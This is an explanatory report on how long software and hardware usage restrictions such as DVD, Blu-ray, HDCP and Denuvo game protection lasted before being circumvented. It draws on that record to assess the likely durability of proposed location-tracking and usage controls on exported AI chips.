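# How Long Software-Enforced Usage Restrictions Survive Circumvention: The DRM Record and Controls on AI Chips

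## What a software usage restriction is and when it counts as broken

A usage restriction is a technical limit, set by a seller or a regulator, on what owners can do with a product. Examples include film discs that play only on licensed players and phones that install only apps their maker has approved. The software or hardware that enforces such limits on films, music, games and other digital goods is called digital rights management, or DRM. Companies have sold restricted products for decades, and some customers have been defeating the restrictions for as long. That history is relevant to governments now considering how long software limits on AI chips would hold if they asked chipmakers to add them.

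On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove where each chip is. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department. Days later the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the act would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to either track the chips' locations or monitor inventories of them. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic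 Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would allow software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as on-site audits.

Much of the public argument has been about whether engineers can build such a mechanism. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This report is about durability, because a mechanism that engineers can build may still fail within a month of release.

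Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Data and algorithms can be copied and shared worldwide, whereas chips are physical objects that can be withheld, and a handful of firms control their supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. But compute governance lacks a track record, and Fleet Intelligence dates only from 2025. Consumer products, by contrast, have sold in the millions to owners with the motive and time to attack them, and the dates of release and defeat are mostly public. The technology is also related. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that much of what on-chip governance needs is already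 in wide use, citing the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps as one example (CNAS, 2024). The consumer record is therefore the largest body of evidence available, though it comes from a different market with different attackers.

### The parts of a restriction

Every restriction has a rule, a check and something that enforces the result. On a phone, the rule might be that only approved apps may run. The check is whether an app has the maker's digital signature, and the operating system enforces the result by blocking any app without one from being installed. The check depends on a secret or a trusted component, in this case the part of the phone that confirms at each start that the operating system is the maker's own. If the owner could replace that part, the check would still run but would no longer be reliable.

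*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2003), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, gives a clear account of what a DRM system has to do. The system starts with a protected file and a licence with terms such as "play once" or "use for one hour". It must keep the user from stripping the protection off the file, cloning the system onto another machine, breaking the licence's rules, or separating the rules from the file. Biddle and colleagues consider it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film. Protecting a film means keeping a secret inside a device the viewer owns, because the device must unscramble the film to show it. Tying a program to one machine requires only that nobody can tamper with the check. A limit on what a chip may do looks more like the program than the film, because the chip holds no content that would be permanently exposed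 once it leaked.

Biddle and colleagues observed in the same passage that attackers had still broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

### Where the trusted part sits

Designers can put the component that a usage restriction depends on in any of several layers of a product. The layer they choose determines who holds the component after the sale and whether the seller can replace it.

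A restriction is weakest when it is in the application itself, such as a game's code, because the buyer then has the whole mechanism on a computer they control. The seller can release an improved version, but old copies stay in circulation, and someone with a working crack (a copy of the product with the restriction removed) has little reason to update. Biddle and colleagues thought a software check on an open personal computer would be "largely meaningless", even inside the operating system, because the owner can replace any component.

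A driver, the software that lets an operating system use a device such as a graphics card, also runs on the owner's computer. The seller writes the driver and can change it at any time. But the owner can keep using an old version, at least until new programs stop working with it, so a mistake in one release may remain on some computers after the seller has fixed it.

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and runs its basic functions. Many devices run only firmware signed with a key that the seller keeps after handing over the device. This puts the seller in a much better position, but to fix a flaw it must still get corrected firmware onto devices that may be offline or whose owners do not want it.

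Silicon is fixed at the factory. Neither the seller nor an owner without a laboratory can alter it, so it is the hardest layer to attack and the only one that nobody can repair after sale. If the flaw is in the chip itself, renewal (the seller's replacement of a broken restriction with new keys, an update or a new model) can only mean a new model, and the old units keep their flaw for as long as they work. An article in The Hill (2022) made this point about chips in general, arguing that a country that fields devices vulnerable by design will be helpless if an adversary takes control of them. For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by feasibility and put enforcement embedded in hardware among the least mature.

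The last option is an online check, which keeps the trusted component with the seller. The product must contact the seller's server before it will start or continue working. The owner never has possession of the server, and the seller can change it quickly. But a server alone can only withhold something it hosts, such as online play. If a program runs wholly on the owner's machine, some local component has to act on the server's answer, and that component sits in one of the layers above. Customers also notice that an online check makes a product they have paid for depend on a connection and on the seller staying in business.

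Most real products combine several layers, and their strength is that of the weakest one an attacker can reach.

### One break, or one break per device

A skilled attacker may need a year to defeat a restriction, but it matters more to the seller whether that work unlocks one device or every device of its type.

Biddle and colleagues used a model of how copies spread to explain why one expert can be enough to defeat a restriction for many users. They used the term "darknet" for all the networks through which people share copies, from friends swapping discs to file-sharing services. The model assumes that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will always obtain a widely sold item in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it if they can and are interested, and that fast connections link them. The tools for defeating a restriction spread in the same way. People shared the code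 that unlocked DVDs through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although the law in principle made it a crime to develop it.

From this they derived a test for any design, called BOBE for "break once, break everywhere". A system is BOBE-weak if what an attacker learns from one unit lets everyone else defeat theirs, and BOBE-strong if that knowledge doesn't help defeat other units. They judged that most commercial systems of the time were BOBE-weak.

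The economics fit in one line. Let *F* be the cost of finding the break, *c* the cost of applying it to one more device, and *N* the number of devices. The cost per device is then

*F*/*N* + *c*.

When circumvention requires only a file, *c* is close to zero and the cost per device falls towards zero as *N* grows. If the discovery costs $1 million and a million people use it, that is $1 each. If every device also needs $500 of skilled bench work, each owner pays $501, and the supply of people who can do the work limits how many devices are circumvented. How much this deters owners depends on the price of the product. Spending $500 makes little sense for a $400 console but is a minor expense for a $40,000 machine.

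A break that requires physical work on one device can still affect every device if they all contain the same secret, because a laboratory only has to extract it once. Biddle and colleagues made this objection to schemes in which all players share a single key, and thought it naive to expect such a key to stay secret for long. Giving each device its own key avoids the problem.

Once a film's copy protection is broken, people can make unlimited free copies, but removing the restriction from a chip doesn't produce more chips. Anyone who wants a thousand unrestricted chips must still obtain a thousand chips.

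### First break, general defeat and survival time

"Broken" can refer to at least two events. The first break is the first public demonstration that a restriction can be defeated. General defeat comes when users without special skill can get round it, using either a crack or a bypass (a method that leaves the product itself mostly unchanged). Survival time runs from a product's release to one of these events, and a figure is nearly useless unless it specifies which.

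The gap between a partial break and a working defeat can be long. On Sony's PlayStation 3, a lone hobbyist demonstrated a partial break in January 2010, and in August an Australian company announced a plug-in product that defeated the restriction. Both dates come from Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). Steil has also published one of the few tables of how long consumer devices took to break. The iPhone entry shows how much these times depend on definitions, since the 2007 version lists one month and the 2010 version lists 11 days for the same phone.

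How long a restriction survives depends on how much people want to break it as well as on how strong it is. In Steil's table, better security generally lasted longer, but Nintendo's GameCube, with rather weak protection, took 12 months to break because potential attackers were busy with Microsoft's Xbox. Steil thinks the PlayStation 3 lasted so long because Sony at first let owners install Linux, a free operating system, which removed the main reason to attack it.

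An average time to defeat can also mislead if it leaves out devices that had not yet been broken. Steil's 2007 table lists twelve devices. Ten have a time to defeat, one has a question mark, and the PlayStation 3 is marked "not yet". The ten times average a little over five months, counting the iPod's "under 12 months" as 12. Adding the PlayStation 3, which was eventually defeated after four years, raises the average to about nine months but the median only from three and a half months to four.

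Dropping the PlayStation 3, the unbroken product, removed the best performer in the group. Excluding unbroken products causes this problem because they tend to be the strongest. Statisticians call such cases censored and include them as minimum values, so in 2007 the PlayStation 3 would be recorded as having survived for at least a year. Counted that way, one device in eleven had lasted more than 12 months, compared with none if the PlayStation 3 was excluded.

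Some restrictions end without being broken because the seller gives up. Biddle and colleagues mention DivX, a rental scheme for DVDs, which failed because of its price, its terms and competition. A seller or regulator planning a new restriction should count withdrawal as a real end. As with a product that is still unbroken, though, it shows only that the protection had lasted until then.

### Hobbyists, commercial outfits, and states or large companies

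Hobbyists are motivated by curiosity, reputation or the wish to run their own programs. Their budgets are small. One commenter on Steil's post said a well-known Xbox hack took less than $200 of equipment and ruined one console. Steil holds that every defeat in the 2007 table began with people who wanted to run Linux or home-made software, and that piracy followed as a side effect. Several readers disagreed sharply, including one who admitted writing such a hack with piracy in mind. Hobbyists usually publish their work, which is why the record has dates.

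Companies sell ways to defeat restrictions, typically as an add-on chip or a plug-in device. In Steil's account, they usually come after hobbyists and package what the hobbyists have found, so they tend to turn a first break into general defeat. The PlayStation 3 was an exception, because a company broke its restrictions first and hobbyists copied the company's work.

States and large companies have laboratories and paid staff, and can buy devices in bulk to experiment on. O'Gara and colleagues want AI chip mechanisms to withstand such attackers, potentially up to state level. The consumer record contains little direct evidence about them. Biddle and colleagues set military and industrial secrets aside because their argument concerned goods sold to "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users". A state that defeats a restriction has no reason to announce it. Since a first break is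 by definition public, the survival times in the record are at best an upper limit on how long a product withstood a well-funded attacker who kept quiet.

### What section 1201 forbids

Technical limits on consumer products have had legal backing in the United States since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 of the act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits making, importing, offering or otherwise trafficking in tools designed mainly to circumvent such measures, or to defeat measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as control over copying.

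Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt classes of works from the ban on the act of circumvention. The exemptions do not cover circumvention tools, so a phone owner may be allowed to unlock a phone even though nobody may sell a tool for doing so. The law also has permanent, conditional exceptions for making programs work together, encryption research and security testing that the computer's owner has authorised.

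Statutory damages in a civil suit range from $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, with a maximum of $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence. Commercial operations therefore face the greatest legal risk. American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies are exempt when they act lawfully, and a foreign government faces little risk from a US copyright suit. The law also covers only measures that protect copyrighted works, and it is far from clear that a limit on where or how fast a chip may operate qualifies.

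## Disc encryption: DVD, Blu-ray and the video cable

The first big court fight over section 1201 was about DVDs. Film studios had sold them since 1996 with a DRM system called the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted each film so that only licensed players could show it. The players worked offline and stored the keys.

### CSS and DeCSS

CSS lasted about three years. On 6 October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program that people could use without knowing how to program. A group called DrinkOrDie had released a less complete program a few weeks earlier, which reportedly failed on some discs, so the first break and general defeat were only weeks apart. A Norwegian appeals court later found that one of Johansen's two collaborators, who have both stayed anonymous, had taken the decryption method from a software player whose maker had left its keys poorly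 protected. One licensee's carelessness was therefore enough to expose every studio's films.

The industry had no practical way to repair CSS. In principle, studios could press new discs that a compromised player's keys could not unlock. But CSS had only a few player identities, according to *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Large numbers of machines shared each identity, so blocking one would have kept many honest customers from playing the new discs.

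CSS's three-year survival probably overstates its strength. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that it fell very soon after better compression, bigger hard disks and faster connections made it practical to share films. Until then there was little to gain from attacking it. The court record suggests another motive, since Johansen's circle wanted to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Under either explanation, serious attempts to break CSS began well after 1996.

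### What the courts stopped

Legal threats against websites began in November 1999, and early in 2000 eight major studios sued several Americans who had posted DeCSS. The court quickly barred them from posting it. Two defendants settled, leaving Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. Its website linked to other sites that offered the program, and the studios counted 313 such links. After a trial, Judge Kaplan (2000) held in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* that posting the program and linking to it both broke the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. The Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

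Norwegian courts, by contrast, acquitted Johansen twice, in early 2003 and on appeal that December, after police had raided his home in 2000. Prosecutors then gave up the case. In January 2004 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, also dropped a lawsuit of its own.

The American rulings bound one magazine and the people who worked with it. Programmers around the world wrote hundreds of equivalent programs, and one wrote the method as a haiku. The law may have had more effect on researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a computer scientist, was threatened with liability if he publicly presented his work on the protection of digital music. Felten later wrote about the next generation of disc encryption on the Princeton blog.

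One reader of that blog defended CSS by arguing that the law had kept DVD-copying products from being widely sold in the United States, while ordinary buyers hardly noticed the restriction. Felten replied that DVDs sold because they were attractive and reasonably priced, and would have sold as well without encryption. DVD sales can't show whether he was right, because no studio tried selling unencrypted discs on a large scale. But CSS still constrained companies after it had stopped constraining individuals, because firms that wanted to make players legally had to take a licence whose terms ruled out open-source players.

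### AACS and the attempt at renewal

For HD DVD and Blu-ray, a consortium that included Disney, Sony, Microsoft and Intel designed a system meant to keep working after a key leaks. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) allows for about two billion player identities, enough for each to belong to one machine or at most a few. When the licensing body, AACS LA, learns that someone has extracted a player's keys, it can blacklist them so that they won't open discs pressed afterwards, though they will still open discs already sold. Before any discs were on sale, Princeton CITP called the design very competent and predicted that it would control who could build players but would not stop people from sharing films.

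The first discs reached shops on 18 April 2006. In December a hobbyist using the name Muslix64 showed how to decrypt individual discs, a process that *More AACS Cracking* (Schneier, 2007) describes as cumbersome. On 13 February 2007 another hobbyist, Arnezami, extended the method to every disc then on sale. The encryption therefore lasted eight months before it was first broken and about ten before it was broken generally. As with CSS, the weak point was software players on home computers.

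AACS LA first used renewal in April 2007, when it announced that it was expiring the keys of the affected programs and told their users to install an online update. It had taken this long partly because, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained, the makers also had to restructure their software, or attackers could have repeated the same analysis. The licence also promised player makers ninety days' notice before a blacklisting. The digital-rights group EFF drew attention to a newspaper's point that everyone with the two main programs had to update, whether or not they had ever copied a film.

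The repaired discs were due on 22 May, 98 days after general defeat. On 17 May Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that SlySoft, which sold copying software, could already open them, and that its program worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft, based in Antigua, had extracted a key from a different player. SlySoft had apparently kept this key secret until AACS LA had blacklisted all the others. Discs in the shops would stay open for months, because the ninety-day notice had to start again.

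AACS LA also tried to suppress the February key by sending legal notices to websites. The key had been on a few sites for months, but by 1 May it was all over the web (Felten 2007, *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*). Wikipedia and the news site Digg at first tried to remove it but later let it stay. A key for the repaired discs appeared on 23 May in a comment on Felten's blog.

The table shows how long each new version of the AACS key data lasted before it was circumvented, where usable dates exist. Versions 2, 5 and 6 never reached the shops.

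| AACS version | First discs on sale | Discs open by | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| 4 | October 2007 | 30 October 2007 | A few weeks at most |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

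The apparent recovery in the last two rows may not be real, because the break dates come from different sources. Those for versions 3, 7 and 8 come from SlySoft's product, while those for versions 9 and 12 come from hobbyists' public postings, and SlySoft's paying customers may have had access to those two sooner. AACS LA was still issuing new versions in 2022, but public break dates are scarce after 2009.

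How much was this worth to the studios? Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a post from January 2007, offers a simple model. Protection earns a studio most on the day a disc comes out, and its value then decays exponentially with a time constant *L*. Attackers need *C* days on average to compromise a new player, and using a compromised player exposes it to blacklisting. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly

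*C*/(*C* + *L*)

of the extra revenue that perfect protection would have brought. If attackers need three weeks and *L* is twelve weeks, the studios keep 20%. If attackers need six months, they keep 68%.

The post's guess was weeks for *C* and months for *L*. One reader thought *L* was also weeks, because no title on a current list of the ten best-selling DVDs had been there for more than five weeks. With both at three weeks, the studios would keep half. But the model has no term for the delay before a blacklisting takes effect, which in 2007 was over three months. With *L* at twelve weeks, a disc released on the day of general defeat would have used up about 70% of its protected value before the first repaired disc went on sale.

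### HDCP and the master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects a film on the cable between the player and the television. Intel developed it and published the first version in 2000. Every device has its own private key, which avoids the main weakness of CSS, but a single master key generates all the device keys.

In 2001 a paper by Crosby and colleagues showed mathematically that outsiders could reconstruct HDCP's master key. HDCP survived for about a year if that counts as the first break, or about ten if only a working defeat counts. The working defeat came in September 2010, when an unknown person posted the master key online. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, reports of the leak appeared on 14 September and Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was real. Intel did not know who had posted the key or how they had got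 it.

Blacklisting could not help, because anyone with the master key could generate new device keys that looked valid. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called the system "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Even so, the leak alone did not lead to widespread circumvention. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a report that using the key would take custom hardware, whereas software alone had defeated CSS. People also had less reason to capture a film from the cable when they could already copy it from the disc.

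TechSpot reported that Intel told reporters several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that Intel could sue anyone who sold a circumvention device. Princeton CITP also expected the big manufacturers to keep their licences, and described HDCP as "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

### Shared secrets and shorter cycles

A common argument against offline controls is that if all devices hold the same kind of secret, it will be permanently exposed. CSS fits this argument well, and so does HDCP. Each HDCP device was meant to have its own private key, but all the keys came from one source. Giving each device its own key is therefore not enough if a single leak can expose the source.

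AACS is a partial exception. Its players were also often offline, and attackers repeatedly extracted their keys, but the system survived because every new disc carried an updated blacklist, which owners had to accept to watch new films. A seller can renew an offline device this way only while its owner still needs something from the seller. The blacklist did not protect films people already had.

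Renewal is also often said to turn one defeat into a series of shorter ones, and from 2006 to August 2008 it did. The time gained fell from ten months to a few weeks at most, and twice to nothing. Princeton CITP had predicted this pattern in April 2007, arguing that in each round attackers would be better organised and know more about how players store their keys. It expected the updated software to be broken within about three weeks. Attackers broke the repaired discs about six weeks after the updates, though with a key from another player. The six-month gaps that followed are the main evidence against the claim, but they are weak evidence because the people reporting had changed.

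The short cycles hurt the studios more than they would hurt the seller of a restricted device, because a device is restricted again once it receives the repair, but a film copied during a gap in protection stays in circulation.

### The darknet paper and what followed

Biddle and his colleagues presented their paper at a workshop in November 2002, three years after DeCSS and more than three years before the first AACS disc. They thought existing DRM typically lasted "months to years", but mostly because it protected material that few people wanted. AACS protected popular material, and its first version lasted ten months. The disc record is also consistent with their assumption that some users will always manage to copy a popular work.

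Biddle and colleagues' business advice was more controversial. They argued that stronger DRM could reduce legal sales, because a protected song is less useful to its buyer than a free, unrestricted copy. A seller facing the darknet should therefore compete on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security". They noted that programs that needed a hardware key had already lost sales to unprotected rivals.

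The music industry largely took this advice and began selling songs without DRM. The film industry took only half of it. Netflix, then a DVD-by-post company, started streaming in January 2007, a few weeks before AACS was broken, and streaming became the convenient and cheap alternative the paper had recommended. But the streaming services kept their DRM, so their success can't show whether the studios could have done without it.

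Streaming also made renewal faster. The film stays on the seller's server until someone requests it, so the service can refuse a compromised app the next time it connects, without waiting for new discs to reach the shops. Pay television had moved in this direction before 2002. Biddle and colleagues described broadcasters that changed their keys every few seconds, and estimated that a provider's exposure to piracy was proportional to the number of customers sharing a key. Faster renewal has not kept streamed films off file-sharing networks, because one successful copy is enough to supply them.

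Biddle and colleagues expected goods sold to corporations to be at less risk, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. The disc cases support this for manufacturers. The large electronics companies kept paying for CSS licences long after 1999, when the technical barrier to building an unlicensed player disappeared.

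## Denuvo and PC games, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo, a company based in Salzburg, Austria, dominates copy protection for PC games. It promises publishers only a period after release in which people who want to play a game have to buy it, whereas the film studios wanted disc encryption to protect a film for as long as they sold it. Denuvo's main product, Denuvo Anti-Tamper, first appeared in the football game FIFA 15 in September 2014, and the company has kept updating it. Pirates keep lists of which protected games they have cracked and when, so the record covers twelve years of one product.

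### Selling a few weeks

Denuvo began as a buyout of the Sony subsidiary that had made SecuROM, the older DRM system at the centre of the dispute over the game Spore. Irdeto, a security company, bought Denuvo in January 2018. Both companies have been open about what the product can do. After the first cracks in 2014, Denuvo conceded that "every protected game eventually gets cracked". In 2026, according to Notebookcheck, Irdeto still said its priority was the initial release period.

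Big games make most of their sales in the first weeks after release. A 2024 study estimated that a crack in the first week costs a game about 20% of its revenue, while one after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. A restriction that holds for three months and then fails completely has therefore done nearly everything the publisher paid for. A regulator limiting what an AI chip can do would need the limit to last for most of the chip's working life, so three months would be a failure.

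Denuvo's software surrounds the publisher's own DRM and makes the program hard to alter, so that nobody can simply delete the DRM check. The first time a customer starts the game, it contacts Denuvo's server, which authorises that computer. The game makes no further online check until the hardware or system software changes. A customer can activate the game on up to five computers in any 24 hours. Denuvo installs no driver, so its trusted component runs in the application, the weakest layer.

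Denuvo made up for this weakness by working its code into each game separately. A crack works for everyone who downloads it, but only for that game, so crackers had to repeat the work of finding one for each title. Under Biddle and colleagues' test, Denuvo was "break once, break everywhere" for the copies of a single game, but not across all the games it protected.

Many customers complained that Denuvo's protection slowed their games, which the company denies. In November 2021, several games stopped working, reportedly because Denuvo had let a domain name expire.

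Many Denuvo restrictions end because the publisher removes the software. DSOGaming's *Resident Evil Requiem uses five different DRMs on PC* lists 28 games from which publishers have removed it. Krafton removed it from The Callisto Protocol after about three months, whereas Square Enix left it in Just Cause 3 for ten years. Little is public about what publishers pay, but Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* repeats unconfirmed reports that they pay by the month, per activation or both, and that the charges end when they remove the software. Such terms would help explain the removals.

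### How long the games lasted

Some copy protection lasted a long time even before Denuvo. In March 2005 Ubisoft released Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory with StarForce, a Russian copy-protection system, and pirates took 424 days to crack it. That was very unusual. According to Tom's Hardware, someone with middling skills could get past the simple disc checks of earlier years in an afternoon.

The table gives the time from each game's official release to a working defeat. All but the first game used Denuvo. Some of the games with late cracks had earlier bypasses.

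| Game | Released | Defeated after | Kind of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory (StarForce) | March 2005 | 424 days | Crack |
| FIFA 15 | September 2014 | At least 10 weeks | Crack |
| Dragon Age: Inquisition | November 2014 | About 2 weeks | Crack |
| Rise of the Tomb Raider | January 2016 | About 6 months | Crack |
| Resident Evil 7 | January 2017 | 5 days | Crack |
| FIFA 18, Middle-earth: Shadow of War | Autumn 2017 | Same day | Crack |
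| Assassin's Creed Origins | October 2017 | About 3 months | Crack |
| Hitman 2 | November 2018 | 3 days before release | Crack |
| Resident Evil 2, Metro Exodus, Devil May Cry 5 | Early 2019 | Within a week | Crack |
| Hogwarts Legacy | February 2023 | About 2 weeks | Crack |
| Doom: The Dark Ages | May 2025 | About 10 months | Crack |
| Stellar Blade | June 2025 | About 11 months | Crack |
| Resident Evil Requiem | February 2026 | Within a day | Bypass |
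| Resident Evil Requiem | February 2026 | 41 days | Crack |
| Pragmata | April 2026 | 1 or 2 days before release | Bypass |
| Pragmata | April 2026 | Almost a month | Crack |
| Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | May 2026 | Same day | Crack |
| 007 First Light | May 2026 | 2 months | Crack |

The table lists only well-known games that were cracked, so it leaves out Denuvo's successes. This omission matters most for 2020 to 2025, when the vast majority of protected games stayed uncracked.

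Tom's Hardware gives a short chronology of the same years. Announcements and reports from the time support its outline but not all of its details.

Crackers reportedly took about a month to break the first version of Denuvo, but how long each game survived depended on its release date. On 1 December 2014, the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had broken Denuvo and would release cracked copies of several games. FIFA 15 had then been on sale for about ten weeks and Dragon Age: Inquisition for about two.

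Tom's Hardware estimates that an updated version then held for about a year and a half. The dates are consistent with this being Denuvo's best early period. In January 2016 3DM's founder, who goes by Bird Sister, gave up on Just Cause 3, which had come out a month earlier, and predicted that pirates would soon have no free games to play. A month later 3DM said it would crack nothing for a year, to see whether sales rose. Denuvo therefore held out so long in 2016 partly because a leading group had stopped trying to crack it. The run also ended before the "rally in 2017" that Tom's Hardware describes. An Italian group called CPY cracked Rise of the Tomb Raider in August 2016, about six months after its release, and in January 2017 it cracked Resident Evil 7 in five days.

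In October 2017 crackers were breaking Denuvo on big games, including FIFA 18 and Middle-earth: Shadow of War, on the day they came out. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted the change at the time in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier 2017). A reader commenting on it called the protection "commercially useless", arguing that a publisher with one day of monopoly probably can't recover the licence fee, the extra customer support and the goodwill it loses.

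Denuvo responded to cracks by releasing new versions of its protection. TechPowerUp reported around the start of 2018 that CPY had defeated version 4.8, supposedly the latest, but that Denuvo already had a successor and the publisher of Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite had already patched it in. Unlike a film on a disc, a game that is already on sale can receive stronger protection through an update.

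The extra layer that made games harder to crack from about 2018 was VMProtect, a separate commercial product that makes a program's code difficult to read, though Tom's Hardware also credits this layer to Denuvo. Ubisoft had already added VMProtect and its own DRM to Assassin's Creed Origins in October 2017, and CPY needed three months to crack that game. The improvement came from a publisher stacking several products, which required no new invention by Denuvo.

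How long Denuvo protection lasted in 2018 and 2019 varied too much to summarize in one figure. Some games lasted for weeks or months, while several of the biggest games of early 2019 lasted less than a week. Hitman 2 was cracked before its release date because customers who ordered early received their copies early, and crackers got one too. Bethesda protected the copy of Rage 2 it sold on Steam, the main PC game store, but sold an unprotected copy through its own shop. Pirates used the unprotected copy, and Bethesda removed Denuvo from the Steam version within two days. Bethesda had exposed its own game, much as a single careless licensee had exposed every studio's DVDs in 1999.

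### When one or two people did the work

Denuvo's strongest period began in 2020. Tom's Hardware reports that from then until 2025 apparently only two people were trying to crack it, first one known as Empress and then one known as voices38. Most games stayed uncracked, and most of the rest were cracked well after their first weeks.

Denuvo's protection seems to have improved while the number of people cracking it fell. Cracking it takes skill, patience and a great deal of free time, usually for no pay, but some of the decline had nothing to do with the software. In July 2018 Bulgarian police, acting on a complaint from Denuvo, raided Voksi, a programmer who had defeated several versions, and Voksi stopped. The right person could still crack a popular game quickly. Empress cracked Hogwarts Legacy about two weeks after its release in February 2023, during the supposed drought in cracks.

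With so few attackers, how long a game's protection survives depends heavily on the order in which they take up the games. voices38 cracked Doom: The Dark Ages after ten months, making it the first game from 2025 to lose its protection entirely. Resident Evil Requiem, a newer game with newer protection, lasted 41 days, according to Flores in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2026*. voices38 wrote that the latest version had only two new features. *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a long period spent preparing the tools, after which the crack itself reportedly took two weeks. In May voices38 cracked Stellar Blade, then eleven months old, and within about a week Pragmata, less than a month old (DSOGaming has the dates). voices38 cracked the new Lego Batman game on 22 May, the day it came out.

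The figure of "9 to 10 days" that circulates for voices38 fits the gap between releases, though it is sometimes presented as the time Denuvo now lasts. *Denuvo起诉破解大神voices38 首次通过法律手段应对D加密破解* (2026), from the Chinese news site 3DM, which shares the cracking group's name, counted nearly 40 games cracked in nearly a year, or roughly one every nine days. Many of those games were years old. For new games in 2026, the time from launch to crack ranged from zero to two months.

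The pace of cracking also depends on how many people are doing it. Cracks for six older games appeared on 5 and 6 September 2026. Notebookcheck reported that the one for Far Cry 5 came from 0xZeOn, a returning cracker who had produced an early crack of Dead Space in 2023. Notebookcheck expected that several dedicated people could defeat new games faster still. If so, an increase in the number of attackers could shorten survival times by months without any change in the software, and the seller cannot reliably forecast such an increase.

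### The bypass of December 2025

Cracks remove Denuvo from a game, but in December 2025 a collective called MKDev bypassed it in Persona 5 Royal while leaving the game mostly unchanged. MKDev used a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to get around the protection from outside. According to Tom's Hardware, Borderlands 4 was the next notable release to be bypassed this way.

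The economic effect was larger than that of any single crack. The whole catalogue had become "break once, break everywhere", because attackers could now adapt one method to game after game.

A hypervisor bypass defeated Denuvo in Resident Evil Requiem within a day of launch, which is as precise as the evidence allows. Tom's Hardware puts the bypass one hour after launch, TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) puts it "mere hours" after, and DSOGaming, writing a few weeks later, dated it to the day after. Crimson Desert was bypassed on its release day in March, and Pragmata was bypassed in April before it went on sale. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* puts the Pragmata bypass two days before release, while DSOGaming reported it the day before.

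Pirates defeated the protection on older games at the same time. TechSpot reported that DenuvOwO, the group behind most of the releases, was putting out tens of bypasses a day. In late April CrackWatch, a Reddit forum where pirates track protected games, listed them all as cracked or bypassed. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* uses "cracked" in its headline, but most of the games had only a bypass. The list also left out virtual-reality games, and it came from pirates who welcomed the result. However, no report contradicts it, and Irdeto did not dispute that the problem was widespread.

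The new method first broke Denuvo in December 2025 and had defeated the system as a whole within about four months. The date of the general defeat is a matter of judgement, because early versions of the method required more of users than most people would or should accept.

### What the bypass asked of its users

Someone who ran an early bypass had to switch off nearly all of Windows' low-level protections and then install a hypervisor written by strangers, which could read and change everything on the computer. Tom's Hardware warned that hundreds of thousands of machines could be left with their protections off, and that even an accidental flaw in the hypervisor would give criminals an almost untraceable way in. Users could turn the protections back on after playing, but Tom's Hardware expected few to do so.

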